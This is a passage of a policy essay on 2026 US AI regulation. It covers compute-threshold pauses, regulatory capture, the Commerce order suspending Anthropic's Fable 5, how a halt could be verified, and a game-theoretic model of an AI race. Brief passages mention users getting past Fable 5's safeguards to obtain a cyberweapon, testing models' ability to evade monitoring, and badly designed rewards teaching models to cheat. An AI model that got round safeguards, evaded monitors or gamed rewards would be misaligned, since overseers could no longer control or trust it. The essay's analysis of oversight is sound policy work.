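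Suppose the leading model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The Sanders-Casar pause would start at 10²⁵, so a challenger could match the leader only by getting the same capability from a ninth of the compute. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, that would take two years. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about 15 months. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed also restricts research on better methods, so the leader's advantage could last as long as the treaty.

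A halt might even be profitable for the leading AI companies, since they could use the machines that now train new models to serve customers instead. But they have raised money by promising much better models, and a long halt would break that promise. Amodei opposes a general pause, which makes it less likely that he expects Anthropic to profit from one.

A moratorium could postpone disputes over detailed rules without avoiding them. Officials would still have to define the limit and grant exemptions, and a company might argue that its new general-purpose model was really a medical tool or a safety experiment. Lobbyists would also press for a convenient date to resume development. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies would then need charters to build or sell advanced AI. Charters are a form of licensing, and in the theory of regulatory capture, a licence that keeps out newcomers is the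 classic example of what companies seek from regulators.

### The order of 12 June 2026

One example of the dangers of government power came from the Trump administration, which had promised not to license AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorise any mandatory licence. The same day Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), warned that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies and gives future administrations leverage over developers, according to ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

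Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

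Sacks, who by then had left his job as White House AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

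The order relied on export law, which the government had never before used to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls its legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives the model, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have exported.

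In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the order at least plausible on its face and the facts unclear. He called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress must set proper standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off.

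None of this proves that the administration acted out of spite. It lifted the controls after 19 days, and in late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, so Anthropic was not its only target. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, even though the think tank is hostile to Trump. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government could check whether the administration had treated the two companies alike.

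The terms on which the models returned were also private. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and it could offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), developers and the public still did not know by mid-October which models the framework covered. Sacks had warned that an approval body would create a queue of models awaiting permission, and the government had in effect created one without publishing its rules.

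### How much discretion a rule leaves

Legislators can limit abuse by choosing rules that leave officials fewer judgments to make:

| Rule | What officials must judge | Scope for favouring or punishing one company |
|---|---|---|
| The same compute limit for everyone | Whether a training run exceeds the number | Small |
| Fixed shares of compute | Which machines serve customers or published safety research | Fairly small |
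| Published capability threshold | Whether a model crossed it in a test | Moderate, though the company can challenge the result |
| Risk ceiling | How likely a company is to cause a catastrophe | Large |
| Unpublished standard | What counts as a danger, and whom to act against | Almost unlimited |

Bias in a risk estimate is also harder to prove than a breach of a compute limit. The AI Futures Project would apply its risk ceiling to the average of several assessors' estimates, and each assessor would have the same weight for every company. This would make it harder for one biased assessor to decide the outcome, but a government that appoints all the assessors could still do so.

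Even a uniform limit on training compute can favour one company over another, depending on the number legislators choose. If one company has just trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and its rival is about to use 6 × 10²⁵, a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ stops only the rival. Legislators should therefore have to explain their choice publicly, and preferably make it before they know which companies' plans it would block.

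A compute limit also cannot deal with a dangerous flaw in a model that is already on sale. An agency needs some discretion for emergencies. The Center for American Progress would give it temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Legal History Blog notes that Congress had a similar dispute in 1906, over whether courts should review meat inspectors' orders.

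A standard can be public while some details stay secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of encryption, where export rules stated the key lengths they covered while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An agency could likewise publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keep its tests secret. If such a threshold had existed in June, Commerce would have had to say that Fable 5 crossed it. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the government would have had to restrict both models or neither.

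### Signs of capture, and Amodei's November plan

An accusation of capture is, by itself, weak evidence of capture. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes companies that complain of capture to defeat regulation, and Sacks wants fewer rules whatever Anthropic's motives are. More useful questions are who would bear the cost of a proposal, whether it would weaken stricter laws, who would choose the assessors, and whether the company lobbies for the same policies it supports in public.

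The waiting period in Amodei's November 2026 plan would take a large advantage from Anthropic and less from rivals with weaker models, because it would delay the use of new models in AI research. METR estimates that this use explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose this rule, although the plan's testing requirements could still slow a new competitor.

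The plan allows lawsuits and stricter state laws, so it also answers much of AI Now's criticism and Sacks's complaint about product liability. It is less reassuring about the independence of assessors. An agency or licensed outsiders would test the models, but the outsiders might come from the same small group of organisations whose independence Sacks disputes.

Anthropic is most open to criticism over its lobbying. When the plan appeared, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. Charlie Bullock similarly complained that the only federal bill they had backed was much weaker than the plan. If Bullock is right, Sacks has found a real gap between what Anthropic says and what it does, but that gap suggests a different kind of capture from the one he alleges. The bill would have replaced stronger rules with weaker ones, as AI Now feared, whereas the plan would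 impose strict rules that cost Anthropic a great deal.

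## Whether either policy could be enforced, at home and abroad

To enforce a rule on AI development, officials have to discover who is breaking it and then make them stop. Stopping a known American company is fairly easy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to take two models offline within hours. Discovering a breach is harder, because officials outside a laboratory can see buildings, power lines and chip purchases but not what the chips are computing.

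Outsiders could check very little about the training delay that Anthropic announced in November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical TechTrenches blog post, accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But securities law does not punish a company for training a dangerous model.

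Evaluators inside a company can see far more than outsiders can, but what they see is sensitive. Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could speed up other developers. If that is right, a leak of an inspector's findings could accelerate the AI race, so a regulator would have to keep those findings secure.

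### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is one of the few things a regulator can measure about a model before it exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute to dangerous-capability tests as the trigger for a pause, because testers look only for the failures they have thought of. The training hardware is also hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the finished model can run on a few.

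The amount of computation used to train a model has become a poor guide to what it can do. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new records. California and New York count a model as a frontier model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so their laws don't cover some of the models they were meant for.

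Those laws probably still cover Anthropic. Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one of its models is above the line, and a single such model makes a company a frontier developer. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as California's report with every release, might not apply to Anthropic's other models. A competitor that trained only efficient models could escape the laws entirely.

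Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the threshold had also left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He conceded that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, which makes the example hard to check. Since June the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the figure in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders-Casar bill. That is more than a tenth of what most of the year's Claude models used, rather than the hundredth that HotAir complained of.

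Legislators would soon have to lower the new threshold as well. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, at which the same drop would take between seven months and just over two years.

Under a safety standard, a model that falls below the computing threshold goes untested. This may be dangerous, but an agency with the power to change the threshold, such as the European Commission, can catch the next one. Missing a model does more damage under a ban, so Scher and colleagues would set the threshold very low and restrict research too. However, officials cannot measure research by counting computing operations.

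### What could replace compute

In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to pass a set score until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which falls as prediction improves. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking emerge below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be.

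Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure but objected that loss does not reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. For example, according to figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers might also respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how each model splits up text.

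Kaplan would instead combine several checks. Besides the embedded evaluators and waiting period in Amodei's plan, developers would measure a finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic has begun publishing some of these figures. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Leading" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic made this count itself, and a regulator would need to be able to repeat it at other companies.

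Capability scores suit a standard better than a ban, because most of them describe a model that already exists, and under a ban developers need to know before training whether they may start. A ban would therefore probably keep a compute limit and use capability scores to decide when to lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches an earlier record with less compute. That requires honest compute figures, but companies usually keep theirs secret, and outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's.

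### Trump, China and the American lead

A trigger in American law would not bind developers in China, and this is the Trump administration's main objection to slowing down. Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. A week later, on 29 September 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord relies mainly on self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. The accord would be a poor basis for a bargain with China because no court could hold the companies to it.

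China's government has called for countries to cooperate on AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation to help them do so. Countries can cooperate on AI without agreeing to stop developing it.

Estimates of the American lead vary with the method. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's average of about seven months and suggests adding two more, because American companies often use their best models in-house for months before releasing them. The figures are compatible, since Raschka's is for one model at one moment and Epoch AI's is an average over time.

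Abiri argues that a brief lead in AI is not worth giving up safety rules for. By the figures Abiri cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that deregulates soon loses its advantage but still lacks the protection it gave up. By then, rivals and criminals have the same dangerous capabilities. This is a strong argument against dropping rules on hacking and biological weapons, because a country's own unsafe models can harm it whether or not it is ahead. The argument is weaker if a lead of a few months could be decisive, for instance because the first country to automate AI research could then pull away from the rest. The rapid spread of capabilities also limits what a national rule can achieve, since a capability that the rule keeps off the market may soon arrive from abroad.

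### When stopping is a country's best choice

Critics of a moratorium often say that no country would join one, because each gains by racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this claim with a game in which two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for the sake of safety. A country that wins safely gets 1. One that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries C. A country's expected payoff is

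P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

where s₁ is the chance that the country avoids a catastrophe if it wins, and s₂ is the same chance for its rival. Roussel and colleagues set this chance at 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose that the two countries are equally capable, that the winner takes everything (W = 1), and that uncertainty about the technology is at the paper's lower level. If only one of them races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%. Its payoffs are then:

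| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.57 | Pause 0.06, race 0.28 | Race |
| 4 | Pause 0.50, race 0.20 | Pause −0.31, race −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | Pause 0.50, race −0.53 | Pause −1.04, race −1.08 | Pause |

If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each country wants to pause if the other will, but not alone. A moratorium then depends on trust, and therefore on inspection. Above 8.9 times, a country does better to pause even if its rival races.

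The first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is smaller (W = 0.7) or if uncertainty about the technology doubles. If one country leads by enough to win 80% of the time when both make the same choice, the follower would not join a pause until C reached about 3.1, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. The leader would agree to a mutual pause at almost any value of C, so the obstacle is getting the follower to agree.

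The paper refutes the claim that racing must always be the rational choice, but it is weaker support for a ban. In its game, a country that pauses may still build superintelligence first, in which case the result is perfectly safe. Under a permanent ban nobody would build it, so the payoffs would be different. The game also leaves out binding standards, since a country can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option of continuing with more precautions, but expect it to be rational only under very specific conditions.

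The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers, but in practice it is political leaders' beliefs that matter. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the first international summits. Trump's enthusiasm for superintelligence is evidence against this, and they accept that competition still dominates.

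### How inspectors would check a halt

If both countries did want to pause, each would need to know that the other had. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governments might check compliance with a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Governments would first track chips from the factory and move every large group of them into monitored data centres. Monitoring equipment there, perhaps with resident inspectors, would confirm that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. Officials would also interview AI researchers regularly about their work. Some of this is possible now:

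| What inspectors would check | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|
| New chips | A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so tracking is practical, but a worldwide register is only a proposal |
| Chips already sold | Most computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled and military chips are hard to find |
| What the chips are doing | Prototypes exist, but they may not withstand a government that wants to cheat |
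| Research | There are proposals for interviews, which a secret state programme could evade |
| Deletion of a banned model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building limits into chips that would stop them after a permitted number of operations or prevent them from joining a larger cluster. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use. Chips could also report their location, but manufacturers would have to put the necessary devices in new hardware, and millions of older chips would lack them.

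Inspectors would have to look beyond the famous laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power. Export controls already give the United States some influence over the rest. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. Such controls restrict a rival's supply of chips but do not show how it uses the ones it has.

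If monitoring equipment proved untrustworthy, governments could switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm that they were off. This would be far more reliable, but people would lose the use of existing AI systems, which most moratorium proposals try to preserve. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can agree to such inspections when they fear the alternative enough. But AI data centres are harder to open to inspectors because they hold commercial secrets and serve ordinary customers.

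### Why a halt may become harder to enforce

Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to enforce a halt before they decide they want one. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more countries. Researchers are learning to train one model across several distant sites, which might let a developer use many small clusters that each escape inspection. More efficient methods also reduce the hardware a secret project would need.

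Enforcement would change most if a model were dangerous in itself or could automate much of AI research, because inspectors would then have to control its use as well. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. If AI systems were doing the research, interviews with human researchers would reveal much less. Claude does enough of Anthropic's research to suggest that this problem may be close, although people still supervise the work.

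Some trends could make inspection easier. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, which would give inspectors fewer companies to watch. Monitoring equipment may also improve. But Barnett's case doesn't depend on every trend being bad, because a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled, and nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment beforehand.

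Barnett therefore wants governments to act now, whether or not they ever order a halt, by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, developing monitoring equipment and talking to China. Supporters of standards could accept most of this, because a government that wants to slow or steer AI development needs much the same information as one that wants to stop it. A regime based on lawsuits or published safety reports needs much less information.

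### One country acting alone

A national standard can work without foreign inspectors because officials enforce it against companies in their own market. Its main gap is foreign open-weight models, which people can download whether or not the developer has passed a test. An American standard would therefore hold back a dangerous capability only until a foreign developer released an open-weight model with it. By the estimates above, that might take three to nine months.

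The standard would not necessarily reduce the United States' lead. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, particularly through distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. It cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap. If safety tests delayed American releases by six months, Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy for about as long, and the true gap might stay the same or even grow.

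A slowdown that restricted American developers' computing power would reduce their lead over Chinese developers, though perhaps by less than people expect. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. By Raschka's estimate, the same cut could eliminate the whole lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they lacked models to copy.

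It is uncertain how much Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. Anthropic says its new defences seem to have cut the data that copiers collect from its models by 90% to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will depend less on American releases, and an American slowdown will do less to slow them. Programming is the hardest skill to protect, because customers can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, even when the company hides the model's reasoning.

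A halt in one country offers the least protection against rivals. Foreign developers can catch up to where American developers stopped by copying their work, and could then continue with their own chips and ideas, though probably more slowly. Researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier models could also move abroad. The United States could halt for a few months and stay ahead if its lead is as long as ChinaTalk's estimate. A permanent American ban might delay superintelligence, but it could not stop another country from building it.
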